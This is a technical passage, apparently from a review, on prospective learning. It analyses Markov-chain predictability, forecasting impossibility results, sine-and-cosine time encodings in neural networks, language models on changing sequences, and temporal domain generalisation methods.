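Regular cycles can also drift away from the calendar. If each block lasts 19, 20 or 21 days with equal probability, the date of the 150th switch has a standard deviation of 10 days, which is half a block. The calendar date is then almost useless for predictions 3,000 days ahead, although the cycle still looks regular from one block to the next.

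De Silva and colleagues found one case in which extrapolation helps even with i.i.d. data. Their learner estimates the probability of a 1 using a prior that has the same effect as 11 ones in 26 earlier draws. After 12 ones in 20 real draws, its estimate is 23/46 = 0.50. The prior's influence will shrink as data accumulate, so the learner can predict which way its estimate will move, and extrapolating gives 0.54. This pattern is in the learner's estimates rather than in the data, and ignoring the bad prior would have given 0.60 without extrapolation.

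### How fast knowledge of the present fades

The third row of the table describes a *two-state Markov chain*, in which the next state depends only on the current one. De Silva and colleagues use it as their example of data that are neither independent nor identically distributed. At each step, the state switches with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays the same.

Let pₖ be the probability that the state k steps from now is the same as today's. It can be the same after k + 1 steps in two ways: it was the same after k steps and stayed, or it was different and switched. Therefore

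pₖ₊₁ = 0.1·pₖ + 0.9·(1 − pₖ) = 0.9 − 0.8·pₖ.

Subtracting 1/2 from both sides gives pₖ₊₁ − 1/2 = −0.8·(pₖ − 1/2). Since p₀ = 1,

pₖ = 1/2 + 1/2·(−0.8)ᵏ.

The factor −0.8 is the second eigenvalue of the chain's transition matrix. The first eigenvalue is 1, and its eigenvector is the even split between the two states, which the chain leaves unchanged. At each step, any departure from the even split changes sign and shrinks by a fifth.

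| Steps ahead | Chance of today's state | Best prediction | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | the other state | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.82 | today's state | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.24 | the other state | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.55 | today's state | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.51 | today's state | 0.49 |

The best plan is thus to predict alternating states, starting with the opposite of today's. Its error k steps ahead is (1 − 0.8ᵏ)/2, which tends to 1/2 as k grows. The average error over the whole future, and so the prospective Bayes risk, is therefore 1/2, the same as for a coin toss.

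If the two staying probabilities differ, the long-run Bayes risk can be below 1/2, but a fixed rule still achieves that risk. De Silva and colleagues give the example of a chain that stays in state 0 with probability 0.9 and in state 1 with probability 0.5. It spends five sixths of its time in state 0, so the best long-run plan is to always predict 0, with a risk of 1/6.

A process can be predictable far ahead even if it has an *invariant distribution*, one that the process leaves unchanged from each step to the next, although they conclude that no such process can be. If the staying probability is 0, the even split is still invariant, but the second eigenvalue is −1 and the chain alternates perfectly, so today's state determines every future state. Knowledge of the present state becomes less useful over time only if the second eigenvalue lies strictly between −1 and 1. With a staying probability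 of 0.01, that knowledge takes 34 steps to lose half its value, compared with about three steps for the chain above.

### Discounting the future

The present state matters again under the discounted risk, in which a loss k steps ahead has weight (1 − γ)·γ^(k−1). The discounted Bayes risk of the chain is

(1 − γ) · Σ γ^(k−1) · (1 − 0.8ᵏ)/2, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

The weights add up to 1, so the first part of the sum is 1/2. The second part is a geometric series, which gives

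1/2 − 0.4·(1 − γ)/(1 − 0.8γ) = 0.1/(1 − 0.8γ).

For γ = 0, only the next step counts and the risk is 0.10. The risk is 0.357 for γ = 0.9 and 0.417 for γ = 0.95, and it approaches 1/2 as γ approaches 1. Even with γ = 0.9, the first three steps have only 27% of the weight, so most of the score depends on later steps, which today's state does little to predict. The value of 0.357 matches the one De Silva and colleagues give, although their printed formula for the powers of the transition matrix contains errors.

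In the simulation, a learner that estimates the transition matrix from past labels and applies it repeatedly to the current state reaches 0.357. A learner that uses only the overall share of 1s stays at chance. The first learner doesn't need an accurate estimate, because the best plan is the same for every staying probability below 1/2. It only needs to see that more than half of the transitions were switches, which has probability 0.998 after ten transitions.

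### The clock and the current state

A learner can use two kinds of information about a changing process. One is the time it is predicting for, and the other is recent history, which shows the current state of the process. If the process keeps to a schedule, knowing the time helps as much in predicting a day ten years ahead as in predicting tomorrow. Recent history can help even when there is no schedule, but it usually becomes less useful the further ahead the learner predicts.

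In a stationary chain, both states are equally likely at every time, so time alone does not help predict the label. If the input includes the previous label, the fixed rule "predict the opposite of the previous label" has an error of 0.10 indefinitely, and ordinary ERM can learn this rule from pairs of successive labels. Time-agnostic ERM therefore fails on this chain only when the input leaves out the previous label, and adding time to the input does not fix this.

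Predicting some processes requires both the clock and the current task. In an example De Silva constructs, two pairs of tasks alternate every ten steps, and within a pair the active task stays the same with probability 0.8 at each step. The clock determines which pair is active but, as De Silva notes, not which task. The predictive value of knowing the current task is multiplied by 0.6 with each step, so a plan for the distant future can rely only on the clock.

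Measures of predictability can miss the first kind of information. De Silva proposes *predictive information*, the mutual information between a process's past and its future, as a possible measure of how hard a process is to learn. It is the amount by which knowing the past reduces uncertainty about the future, and it equals 0.53 bits for the two-state chain in its long-run distribution. De Silva conjectures that processes with more predictive information need less data, and that those with little are close to i.i.d. and have few changes that can be anticipated.

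The alternating labels with independent noise contradict this as stated. Their past and future are independent, so their predictive information is zero, yet ERM over period-two rules needs at most 24 steps to learn them at a noise level of 0.1. To cover this case, the measure would have to include the learner's uncertainty about the pattern. For example, if a coin toss decides which labelling holds on odd days, the past carries information about the future, and the predictive information approaches one bit.

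### Networks on a stationary chain

De Silva and colleagues tested neural networks on tasks that switch according to this chain. In the simplest version, the input is a number, and the label is its sign in one task and the opposite in the other. Another version uses images of handwritten digits (MNIST), and a third uses images of everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10). Both image versions have five classes, and the second task shifts every label by one. The researchers compared prospective ERM with follow-the-leader, which used the same kind of network without the time input.

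On the long-run average, both networks approached the Bayes risk, as expected when a fixed rule can achieve it. De Silva and colleagues again found similar scores for the two with a discount factor of 0.95. In that case the ideal risk is 0.417, but a fixed rule averages at least 0.489, even if it is chosen to suit the current state. A time-aware network that does no better than a fixed rule has therefore failed to use the current state.

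This happens because prospective ERM minimises a plain average of past errors, which gives the latest steps no special weight. A network that receives the time can represent either of the two possible alternating sequences, and the ideal plan is one of them. But the chain stays put about once every ten steps, and each time the correct sequence changes. Over a record of 10,000 steps, both sequences have training errors that are usually within 0.03 of 1/2, so minimising the average doesn't reliably select the one that is correct now.

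The guarantee for discounted losses doesn't cover this chain either, because no multiple of the long-run excess risk can bound the discounted excess risk. Every sequence has a long-run excess of zero, but with γ = 0.9 the wrong alternating sequence has a discounted risk of 0.643, which is 0.286 above the ideal. De Silva and colleagues nevertheless use this chain to motivate discounting.

The experiment is also too noisy to measure the gap precisely. Each trained network was scored on a single future sequence, and the scores were averaged over five runs. At γ = 0.95, even the ideal plan's score has a standard deviation of 0.20 across sequences, so the average of five has a standard error of 0.09, slightly more than the difference between 0.417 and 0.5. Repeating the test at many training times reduces the noise, but a small advantage could still go unnoticed.

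### When to read recent data instead

A model that uses recent data works better when changes come at irregular times, the current state persists or alternates strongly enough to be informative, and labels arrive promptly. In the chain, delaying labels by one extra step raises the error from 0.10 to 0.18, and delaying them by ten raises it to 0.46. Only a pattern tied to the clock can help when delays are that long or plans are made far in advance.

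De Silva and colleagues accept that recurrent neural networks, which keep a summary of earlier inputs, are reasonable candidates for prospective learning if they meet the conditions of Theorem 1. But they did not test one in their network experiments on the stationary chain. The simulation with an estimated transition matrix succeeded, which suggests that a recurrent network could have closed the gap.

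They also remark that prospective ERM can learn from hidden Markov models. The hypothesis class they propose contains sequences in which the last k rules determine the next one. If there are finitely many rules, some stretch of k rules must eventually recur, and the sequence repeats from then on. Every sequence in the class therefore ends up in a cycle, and its rules do not depend on new labels. On the two-state chain, all these sequences have a long-run loss of 1/2.

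The class can also be too small for a simple cycle. Suppose three hidden states follow one another in a fixed order and the correct rules are A, A, B, where B is the opposite of A. If the learner has only these two rules and k = 1, rule A must always have the same successor, so the correct sequence is not in the class. The best remaining choice is A throughout, which is wrong a third of the time. With k = 2, the problem disappears. (With infinitely many rules, a sequence need never repeat, and the class is not countable as the remark assumes.)

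De Silva and colleagues apply the remark to a language model that always outputs its most likely next token, so that its last k tokens determine the next one. This output is learnable in the long run because it must eventually repeat. But with only two possible tokens and k = 20, the cycle could be over a million tokens long. The remark shows that deterministic recurrence is learnable in principle. It does not cover random switching, which is left to models that read recent data.

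### What no forecaster can guarantee

The two-state chain is easy to learn because a single number describes it. In 1975, Thomas Cover asked two questions about what a forecaster could achieve knowing only that a sequence of 0s and 1s is stationary and *ergodic*, meaning that long-run averages in a single history equal the expected values. *On Sequential Estimation and Prediction for Discrete Time Series* (Morvai and Weiss, 2007) surveys the answers.

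Cover's first question was whether some method can estimate the probability of the next symbol, given all symbols so far, with an error that tends to zero with probability one. David Bailey proved in 1976 that no method does this for every stationary ergodic process, and Boris Ryabko later found a simpler argument. In the second question, the moment to be forecast is fixed, and the forecaster sees more and more of the past before it. Donald Ornstein showed that a method exists for this version. A forecaster can therefore learn the probabilities for one particular day by collecting ever older market records, but has no guarantee that forecasts made for each new day will stay accurate from some day on.

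Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz (1998), in *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series*, give an exact statement and a short proof of the negative result. For every forecasting method, there is a stationary ergodic process of 0s and 1s on which, with probability at least 1/8, the method's error is 1/4 or more infinitely often. The proof builds the process to defeat the given method:

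1. A hidden chain moves through the states 0, 1, 2 and so on. From state 2 onwards, it either moves up by one or returns to 0, each with probability 1/2.
2. States 0 and 1 produce the symbol 0, and all later even states produce 1. The symbols for the later odd states remain to be chosen.
3. When the chain first reaches state 2k, the forecaster has never seen state 2k + 1. The true probability that the next symbol is 1 is 1/2 if that state produces a 1, and 0 if it produces a 0.
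4. The forecaster's estimate is either at least 1/4 or below it. The proof finds the more likely case and picks the symbol that makes the estimate wrong by at least 1/4.

The chain starts in state 0 with probability 1/4, so the more likely of the two cases has probability at least 1/8. The same problem occurs at every k, so the forecaster keeps making large errors.

However, these errors become very rare. The chain spends only about one step in a million in state 20, and that fraction halves with each later state. Morvai and Weiss describe a method whose average error tends to zero with probability one on every stationary ergodic process with finitely many symbols. A large error is also unlikely at any single late time. Bailey's theorem rules out only accuracy at all late times at once.

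The method finds earlier occurrences of the latest k symbols and averages what followed them. It uses the largest k, up to a limit, for which the record contains enough matches. If the influence of the distant past fades uniformly, the method's error tends to zero at all late times too. But the limit on k grows extremely slowly as the record gets longer. For sequences of 0s and 1s, the method uses at most one previous symbol until the record is over a million steps long, and it needs a record of about 10³⁰ steps to match ten symbols.

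Györfi and colleagues show that if the number of possible symbols is finite and the forecaster knows that only the last N symbols matter, counting what followed each block of N symbols is enough. With infinitely many possible symbols, every method can fail, even on a chain that depends only on its current state. *Forward estimation for ergodic time series* (2007) explains that whenever a new state appears, the forecaster has no record of what follows it.

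Ryabko and Ryabko (2015), in *Predicting the outcomes of every process for which an asymptotically accurate stationary …*, extend the impossibility result beyond stationary processes. They show that no single method can succeed on every process that some stationary predictor eventually forecasts accurately. Knowing that such a predictor exists is therefore not enough to find one from the data.

The Bayes risk is the error that remains for a forecaster who already knows the true probabilities. It is 1/2 for fair coin tosses, although their probabilities are easy to learn. De Silva and colleagues cite the results of Bailey and Ryabko as a reason why the prospective Bayes risk may be above zero, but Bailey's theorem concerns a separate matter, which is how well a forecaster can learn the true probabilities.

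## How time is encoded, and tests on constructed problems

No method can forecast every process, so a learner has to favour some patterns of change over others. When prospective ERM uses a neural network, this preference comes mainly from the *time encoding*, the numbers that represent time in the network's input. De Silva and colleagues built their encoding from regular cycles and tested it mostly on tasks that alternate in regular cycles. Their networks did well, but the encoding already included the length of every cycle in the tests.

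### A clock with 25 hands

The simplest encoding of time is the step number t, but with this encoding a typical network fails when two opposite tasks keep alternating. Most networks consist of *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), each of which outputs either zero or a linear function of its inputs. For a given input x, the output of such a network is therefore a function of t with finitely many straight pieces. The last piece continues forever, so the predicted label eventually stops changing, and the network is wrong half the time in the long run.

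De Silva and colleagues replace t with 25 sines and 25 cosines:

φ(t) = (sin ω₁t, …, sin ω₂₅t, cos ω₁t, …, cos ω₂₅t), where ωᵢ = π/i.

The i-th sine and cosine repeat every 2i steps, so the periods are 2, 4, 6, ..., 50. (One sentence in the paper's appendix gives the frequencies as 2π/i, which would halve the periods, but the main text and De Silva's thesis give π/i.) All 50 numbers stay between −1 and 1 however large t becomes, so future times don't produce inputs outside the range of the training data.

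Each sine and cosine pair works like the hand of a clock that goes round once every 2i steps. In the main tests, either two tasks swap every 20 steps or four tasks take turns of 10 steps each. Both cycles are 40 steps long, and the twentieth hand goes round in exactly that time. With two tasks, the sum

cos(π/40)·sin(πt/20) − sin(π/40)·cos(πt/20)

equals sin(π(t − ½)/20). It is positive at steps 1 to 20, negative at steps 21 to 40, and stays in step with the tasks for ever. A weighted sum of two of the 50 inputs is therefore enough to identify the current task. With four tasks, the network only needs to know which quarter of the dial the hand is in.

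Training still has to find the part of the time encoding whose period matches the problem's cycle. A network could instead memorise the training data, because the 50 numbers together repeat only after about 53.5 billion steps, which gives every step its own code. De Silva and colleagues trained each network for 100 passes through the data, long after it had stopped making errors on them, so its errors on later data, rather than its training error, show whether it found the cycle. On the two-task problem, networks trained on about 400 steps already had a risk of zero on the thousands of steps that followed. They must have relied on the matching period, because two rules with periods of 40 and 42 that start aligned are exactly opposed after 420 steps.

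### Cycles outside the list

The hands cover more than the 25 listed periods. For example, a position in a 14-day cycle also determines the day of the week. In the same way, every whole-number period up to 25 can be read from the hand with twice that period. A network can also combine hands to get other periods. For example, the angle between the hands with periods 24 and 40 makes a full turn in 60 steps.

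However, a network cannot reproduce a yearly cycle in daily data indefinitely. Any pattern it computes from these 50 numbers repeats after 53.5 billion steps. If the pattern also repeats every 365 steps, it must repeat every 5, the greatest common divisor of the two lengths. The network can match a yearly cycle throughout the training record, but it must deviate from the cycle at some later point.

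The same happens if two tasks swap every 29 steps, a cycle of 58 steps. A rule based on the nearest hand, which has a period of 50, goes from fully right to fully wrong in about 180 steps and is right about half the time in the long run. The network can still fit the whole training record by mixing in other hands, so its user might see a perfect fit followed by predictions no better than chance. The published tests don't include such a case, because their cycles last 10, 20 or 40 steps, all of which are on the list.

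One comparison shows how much the choice of frequencies matters. The original Transformer, the network design behind most language models, marks the positions of words with sines and cosines of frequencies 1/10000^(2i/d), where d is the length of the encoding. De Silva and colleagues found that networks using these frequencies did poorly on their tests with handwritten digits, which they explain by noting that many of the numbers change too slowly to be informative. With d = 50, 20 of the 25 periods are longer than 50 steps and 12 are longer than 1,000. Another problem is that the period closest to 40 is 39.6. A sine or cosine with that period fits a short record well, but drifts from the 40-step cycle by a full 10-step turn about every 1,100 steps.

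### Where the time enters the network

For the one-dimensional problem and the handwritten digits (MNIST), De Silva and colleagues used a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a network of fully connected layers, with two hidden layers of 256 units each. They joined the time encoding directly to the input. For the colour photographs (CIFAR-10), they used a small convolutional network with about 120,000 parameters. Its three convolutional layers detect local patterns across the image, and the time encoding joins their output shortly before the final classification.

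Joining the encoding to the image raised the risk on CIFAR-10 by almost 0.2. Adding the encoding later suits these tasks because only an image's label depends on the time, and each label is the class number minus a shift of 0, 3, 5 or 7, depending on the task. The convolutional layers can therefore learn to recognise the classes from all the data, and the time only has to affect the last stage. If the appearance of the images changed over time, adding the encoding earlier might work better.

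### Tasks that take turns

In the two-task problem, the input lies between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1. The label is the input's sign for 20 steps and the opposite sign for the next 20. The image problems use four tasks. Task 1 contains classes 1 to 5, task 2 classes 4 to 7, task 3 classes 6 to 9 and task 4 classes 8 to 10. Each task numbers its own classes from 1, so an image of class 6 has label 3 in task 2 and label 1 in task 3.

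De Silva and colleagues generated 10,000 steps for the one-dimensional problem and 50,000 for the images. At 15 to 40 points along each sequence, they trained a network on the data up to that point and measured its error on the rest. They averaged the results over five random seeds, which determined both the data and the network's starting weights.

The reported chance risk is 0.5 for the two-task problem and 0.742 for the images. The second figure is the error from always answering 1. It is a poor baseline for measuring how much ignoring time increases risk, because a fixed rule that recognises every image can achieve a risk of 0.35. Six of the ten classes occur in two tasks and the other four in only one, so the rule can label those four correctly every time and choose the more frequent label for each of the other six.

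The table compares this benchmark with the networks' results. The figures for the best fixed rule and the Bayes risk assume that every image is recognisable. The last two rows are for tests in which chance also affects the order of the tasks.

| Test | Chance | Best fixed rule | Bayes risk | Network with time encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, 20 steps each | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 by about step 400 |
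| MNIST, four tasks in turn | 0.742 | 0.35 | 0 | below 0.1 by step 2,000 |
| CIFAR-10, four tasks in turn | 0.742 | 0.35 | 0 | below 0.2 by step 15,000 |
| Images, random task within each pair | 0.742 | 0.35 | 0.225 | close to the Bayes risk |
| Two tasks, random switches with resets | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.277 | close to the Bayes risk |

On both image problems the networks did better than any fixed rule could, so they must have used the time. Joining the time to the CIFAR-10 images raised the risk by almost 0.2, back to roughly 0.35, which cancelled most or all of this advantage. The errors that remained in the better version may have little to do with time, because these photographs are hard for a small convolutional network to classify even within a single task. Giving the network the true task number in place of the time would separate the two sources of error.

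The network's speed on the two-task problem is less remarkable than it looks, because a simple table learns about as fast if it is given the cycle length of 40 steps. The table has one entry for each step of the cycle and each sign of the input, and the learner guesses wherever an entry is missing. At the end of each cycle, its expected error is ½·2^(−t/40), where t is the number of steps so far. This is 0.0005 after 400 steps. The network, however, also had to find the length of the cycle.

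### The three baselines

De Silva and colleagues compared their networks with three methods that ignore time. Follow-the-leader trains a new network on all past data. *Online stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) updates a single network once per step, using the latest eight examples. *Bayesian gradient descent* keeps a probability distribution over the network's weights and updates it as data arrive. Its designers meant it for data streams in which the learner isn't told when a task begins or ends.

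All three had a much higher prospective risk than the networks with a time encoding. On the two-task problem they could not do better, because the test froze each method's current predictor for the entire future and every fixed rule has a long-run loss of 1/2. Their errors jumped at every switch, then fell as the online methods adapted. A learner that kept receiving labels could have had an error of 0.05, like the newcomer who relies on the latest tasting.

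De Silva writes in the thesis that follow-the-leader was at or near chance in all of these experiments, and attributes this to the limits of time-agnostic rules. That explanation is incomplete for the image problems, where a fixed rule could have had a risk of 0.35. If follow-the-leader's risk really was near 0.742, something other than the missing time input raised it. Forgetting is a more likely explanation for the online methods. A network that retains only the current task can reliably label just a quarter of future data, so its risk can be as high as 0.75.

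The baselines don't show how the time encoding compares with other ways of predicting a cycle, such as a network that takes recent labelled examples, or a period estimated by a standard method, as input. De Silva and colleagues left out time-series methods because these usually forecast a fixed time ahead, work on low-dimensional signals and ignore the accompanying inputs.

### Cycles with a random element

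A harder set of tests uses the process in which two pairs of tasks alternate every 10 steps and a Markov chain picks the task within each pair. For images, if both tasks in a pair are equally common, the risk of the best long-range plan is 0.2 when tasks 1 and 2 are active and 0.25 when tasks 3 and 4 are, or 0.225 on average. The networks with a time encoding came close to the Bayes risk on the one-dimensional, MNIST and CIFAR-10 versions alike, and the baselines did not. (The "one-dimensional" problem has two-dimensional inputs in this version.)

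The networks needed more data than on the regular schedule. De Silva attributes this to their also having to estimate the chain's transition probabilities, but the best long-run plan doesn't depend on those probabilities as long as the two tasks in each pair are equally common. A simpler explanation is that the labels are now noisy. Within the same half of the cycle, an image of class 4 has label 4 on some steps and label 1 on others, and the network needs many examples to learn which is more frequent.

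Another test makes a random process predictable by adding a schedule. It takes the stationary two-state chain, on which knowing the time didn't help, and returns it to the first task every 10 steps, so knowing the time now gives the number of steps since the last reset. Averaging the chain's error of (1 − 0.8ᵏ)/2 over k = 0 to 9 steps since the reset gives a Bayes risk of 0.277. The best fixed rule, which always assumes the first task, has a risk of 0.475. De Silva and colleagues found that the networks with a time encoding approached the Bayes risk, while follow-the-leader did not.

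### Trends and powers of time

Bai and colleagues tested what happens when the encoding doesn't match the process. They compared the sines and cosines with powers of time, (t, t², …, t^d), on two problems. In one, two opposite tasks swap every 10 steps. The other is the earlier trend problem with two moving clusters. The sines and cosines did best on the alternating tasks but failed on the trend, and the reverse was true of the powers.

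Both failures follow from the functions a network can build from each encoding. Sines and cosines stay between −1 and 1, so the boundary that a network derives from them can't rise without limit. Eventually both clusters lie above it, and the network gives them the same label and is wrong half the time. With powers of time, a ReLU network's output for a given input consists of finitely many polynomial pieces. Each piece changes sign only a limited number of times, so the predicted label eventually stops changing, but the alternating tasks require a change every 10 steps.

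High powers also cause practical difficulties, and the trend in this test needs only the first power. At t = 1,000, the thirteenth power is too large for standard single-precision arithmetic, so a user has to rescale time or leave the high powers out. If time runs from 0 to 1 over the training record, the tenth power reaches 1,024 when the record has doubled in length, and even a small error in its weight can then dominate the forecast.

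Many real processes have both a trend and a cycle. A network could take both encodings as input, but a short record may not be enough to tell which one applies, because a quarter of a slow cycle looks much like a trend. Bai and colleagues tested the two encodings separately.

### Missing data and training in one pass

In the experiments so far, each step had exactly one example. Bai and colleagues also drew the number of examples at each step from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, so that on average 37% of steps have no example and 26% have more than one. The MLP with a time encoding did about as well as before on the alternating tasks, and follow-the-leader stayed at chance.

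The gaps did so little harm because the network receives the actual time of each example, so a gap doesn't shift the examples after it. A learner that counted examples instead of steps would lose its place in the cycle, because after 100 steps the number of examples has a standard deviation of 10, which is the length of a whole turn.

Bai and colleagues also trained a network in a single pass, updating it once on each new example and then discarding the example. It reached the best possible risk on the alternating tasks, but needed about 2,500 examples, while the network that trained repeatedly on stored data needed about 250. They attribute the difference to the repeated use of each example. Collecting 2,500 examples takes 125 full cycles, which is practical if a cycle lasts a day but not if it lasts a year.

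### Boosted trees

*Gradient-boosted trees* often do better than neural networks on data in tables. A decision tree sorts examples into groups by a series of questions, such as whether an input is above some threshold, and makes the same prediction for every example in a group. Boosting adds trees one at a time, training each new tree to correct errors left by the earlier ones.

Trees can't extrapolate from raw time. Suppose a tree trains on steps 1 to 1,000. Every useful split on time, such as t > 990, has a threshold in that range, so every future step falls on the same side of each split as step 1,000. The tree therefore applies the rule it learned for the end of the training period to all future steps. Powers of time don't help, because they also keep growing beyond every threshold.

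Sines and cosines solve this for cycles, because their future values have already occurred. If two tasks swap every 10 steps, a tree can first split on whether sin(πt/10) is above 0.15, which is true at steps 1 to 9, and then on whether it is below −0.15, which is true at steps 11 to 19. At steps 10 and 20 the sine is zero, so a third split on the sign of the cosine separates them. The same three splits work in every later cycle.

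Bai and colleagues gave boosted trees the same time encoding as the networks and added two pure noise inputs to the data. On the alternating tasks and on the random tasks in pairs, both the trees and an MLP approached the Bayes risk, and the trees needed less data. Boosted trees without the time input didn't converge reliably. The trees may have an advantage because only a few of the 50 time inputs matter, and a tree can ignore the rest by not splitting on them. But these trees would fail on a steady trend unless they had an input with the trend already removed, such as an example's distance from the estimated boundary.

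### Choosing an encoding

De Silva compares the encoding to other modelling choices, such as a network's architecture, and lists how to choose it as an open question. A learner could try several encodings and keep the one that predicts held-out data best, or train a small network jointly with the predictor to produce the encoding. Enough sines and cosines can approximate any pattern over a limited stretch of time, but the number needed might be impractically large. De Silva suspects that no fixed encoding works for every process.

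Comparing encodings on held-out data works only if the data come from the end of the record. If the held-out examples are picked at random from the whole record, most of them lie between training steps from the same turn, so a network that has memorised which task was active at each time would score almost perfectly. Its predictions for the next cycle could still be no better than chance. The held-out data should also cover several cycles, because a rule with a slightly wrong period still predicts mostly correctly at first.

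When people know the dates of coming changes, they can encode those dates. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026) did this with small Transformers in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*. Each sequence had 30 input-output pairs, and the linear rule connecting inputs to outputs changed once, between steps 10 and 20. Depending on the version, the encoding gave the exact time of the change, gave the range of possible times, gave no information about the change, or revealed the change only after it had happened.

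Given the exact time of the change in advance, the Transformer nearly matched a regression that used only data from the current rule. It also did best before the change, because the other versions had to allow for the possibility that the change had already happened. Given only the range of possible times, the Transformer closely followed the best available strategy, which weights each possible time by its probability. In another test, the second rule was roughly the first with its sign reversed, much like a flipped label. The Transformer given information about the change used the old data with the sign reversed instead of discarding them. Dudley and colleagues also found that adding such information improved a pretrained model's forecasts of epidemics and financial volatility.

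Other encodings describe the distance between two observations instead of their dates. *Beyond Static Positional Encoding* (2026) proves that fixed encodings of position can be suboptimal for forecasting when the dependence between past and future values changes. Its method learns to weight each time lag based on the current input. This can help a model use recent observations, but a lag alone doesn't show where in a yearly cycle a forecast falls.

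### Language models on changing sequences

Language models already encode position, and in 2024 De Silva and colleagues tested whether they could learn prospectively from examples in a prompt. They gave Meta's Llama-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, two small open-weight models, a sequence of 1 to 100 zeros and ones and a description of the type of process that generated it. They then asked each model for the 20 most likely next outcomes. They tested independent draws, draws whose probabilities swapped at every step, and a two-state Markov chain, with 100 sequences for each setting.

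Neither model improved with more data, and neither reached the Bayes risk even on independent draws. De Silva and colleagues concluded that the models did not seem to learn prospectively, but acknowledged that the test was not definitive. In brief trials of larger models, a version of ChatGPT handled the independent draws correctly but not the other two processes. GPT-4o and Gemini described the right steps for the Markov chain but did not carry them out.

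Besides the ability to learn from a sequence, the test measured whether a model wrote the most likely continuation instead of a typical one. If 80% of independent draws are ones, the best answer is 20 ones in a row, with an average error of 20%. A continuation with the same mix of zeros and ones as the record has an average error of 32%, so a model could estimate the proportion correctly and still get a poor score. On the Markov chain, a good model could not score much better than a weak one. If the chain switched with probability 0.9, as in the other experiments, even the best prediction would have an average error of 40% over the next 20 steps.

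A year later, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, got a very different result with models from the Qwen and Llama families. They tested the models on 234 hidden Markov processes, with 4,096 sequences for each, and asked them to predict only the next observation. Accuracy generally rose with the length of the sequence, and on many processes it came close to that of a standard algorithm that knew the true probabilities. In a representative comparison, Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the size of the models in the 2024 test, did better than both the usual statistical method for fitting such processes and small networks trained on the data.

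Dai and colleagues found that the models did best when the sequences contained little randomness and the influence of the past faded quickly. In these tests, the hidden states changed from step to step, but the probabilities that governed them stayed fixed. The models were also given each true observation before predicting the next one, whereas the 2024 test required 20 predictions without any feedback. So language models can use recent data to infer the current state of a process, and the 2024 failure doesn't indicate a general inability to learn from sequences. Because Dai and colleagues tested only next-step prediction, their results don't show whether current models can continue a regular alternation far ahead.

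Other experiments measure how models react after a rule changes. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used a card-sorting test in which participants must work out the sorting rule from feedback, and the rule changes during the test. All the language models except DeepSeek did better than the human participants and came close to the best possible strategy. When these models made mistakes, they more often stuck to the old rule than made other kinds of error.

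*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, on a choice between two options whose chances of reward swapped halfway through. In some runs, Centaur showed no sign of adapting to the swap. The chances swapped only once, so a model could not have used an earlier swap in the same run to predict the timing.

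## Results on data that drift naturally

In the tests so far, researchers chose how the data would change. News headlines, house prices and satellite photographs drift naturally, and much of the evidence on whether time-aware learning helps with such data comes from *temporal domain generalisation*. In this setting, the data fall into successive periods, such as the years from 2007 to 2022. The learner trains on the earlier periods and predicts the later ones without retraining, so its score resembles prospective risk over a limited horizon.

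### How the methods extrapolate

The design closest to prospective ERM is *gradient interpolation*, which Anshul Nasery and colleagues introduced in 2021. Its network F(x, t) takes the time as an input, and training adds a penalty for abrupt change. For an example (x, y) from time t, the learner goes to a nearby time t − δ, extends the network's output from there in a straight line,

F(x, t − δ) + δ · ∂F(x, t − δ)/∂t,

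and adds the loss of this extended output on the true label y. It uses the δ within a small range that makes the loss highest. A network that has memorised each period separately tends to have erratic slopes between periods and pays a high penalty, while one whose output changes steadily pays little.

The penalty suits slow change. Suppose the right answer moves round a circle by 18° per period. A straight line along the tangent reaches 17.4° after one period, which is close, but only 57.5° after five periods, when the right answer has moved 90°. If labels flip at every step and the network has learned the correct pattern cos(πt), its slope at each step is zero. Extending a line from there by one full step predicts the wrong label, so the penalty would count against the correct rule.

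Other designs model how the predictor's weights change over time, instead of giving the predictor time as an input. In DRAIN (2023), a recurrent network generates each period's weights from those of the period before. Training adjusts the recurrent network so that each generated predictor does well on its own period, and running the network for more steps gives weights for future periods. Koodos (2024) compresses each period's weights into a short list of numbers, fits continuous-time linear dynamics to how those numbers change, and expands the extrapolated numbers back into weights. Because it models time as continuous, it can handle periods at irregular intervals.

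Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FreKoo++*, describe the compressed path as a sum of waves:

z(t) = Σ e^(σₖt) · [pₖ·cos(ωₖt) + qₖ·sin(ωₖt)].

The method learns each wave's frequency ωₖ, its rate of growth or decay σₖ, and the coefficients pₖ and qₖ. To forecast, it extends the slow, lasting waves to the future date and holds the fast or fading ones at their last value, on the assumption that these are mostly noise. Yu and colleagues prove that if the true path has this form and no wave grows, the error of the extended part increases at most in proportion to the horizon. Still, a small error in a wave's period eventually puts the forecast out of phase with the true path, as it did with fixed sines and cosines.

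Methods that model every weight become very expensive for large networks. A common economy is *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves each large weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product BA of two thin matrices. Even then, as Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, point out, Koodos needed 466 million trainable parameters to model the path of an adapter with 225,000. Their own method, LoTiC, inserts a small square matrix that changes with time:

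W + B·F(t)·A, with F(t) = exp(tM).

B, A and M stay fixed after training, and only F(t) varies. For the largest model tested, LLaMA-3 with 8 billion parameters, this adds 6,144 trainable parameters to LoRA's 4.7 million.

Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, avoid generating new weights altogether. Their method (TEA) works as follows:

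1. Train a base model by ordinary ERM on all past periods.
2. Fine-tune it on one period at a time, from the latest to the earliest, with a penalty on large changes to the weights. Keep one "expert" per period.
3. Find the few directions in which the experts' weights differ most from the base model's, and record each expert's position along them.
4. Forecast the position for the future period with a standard time-series model.
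5. Average the experts' weights, with larger shares for experts closer to the forecast position.

No share is negative, so the result is always a mixture of past models. The time-series forecast sets the mixture but can't move the weights outside the range the experts cover. Training takes about a third longer than with ERM.

### Gains on rotating data

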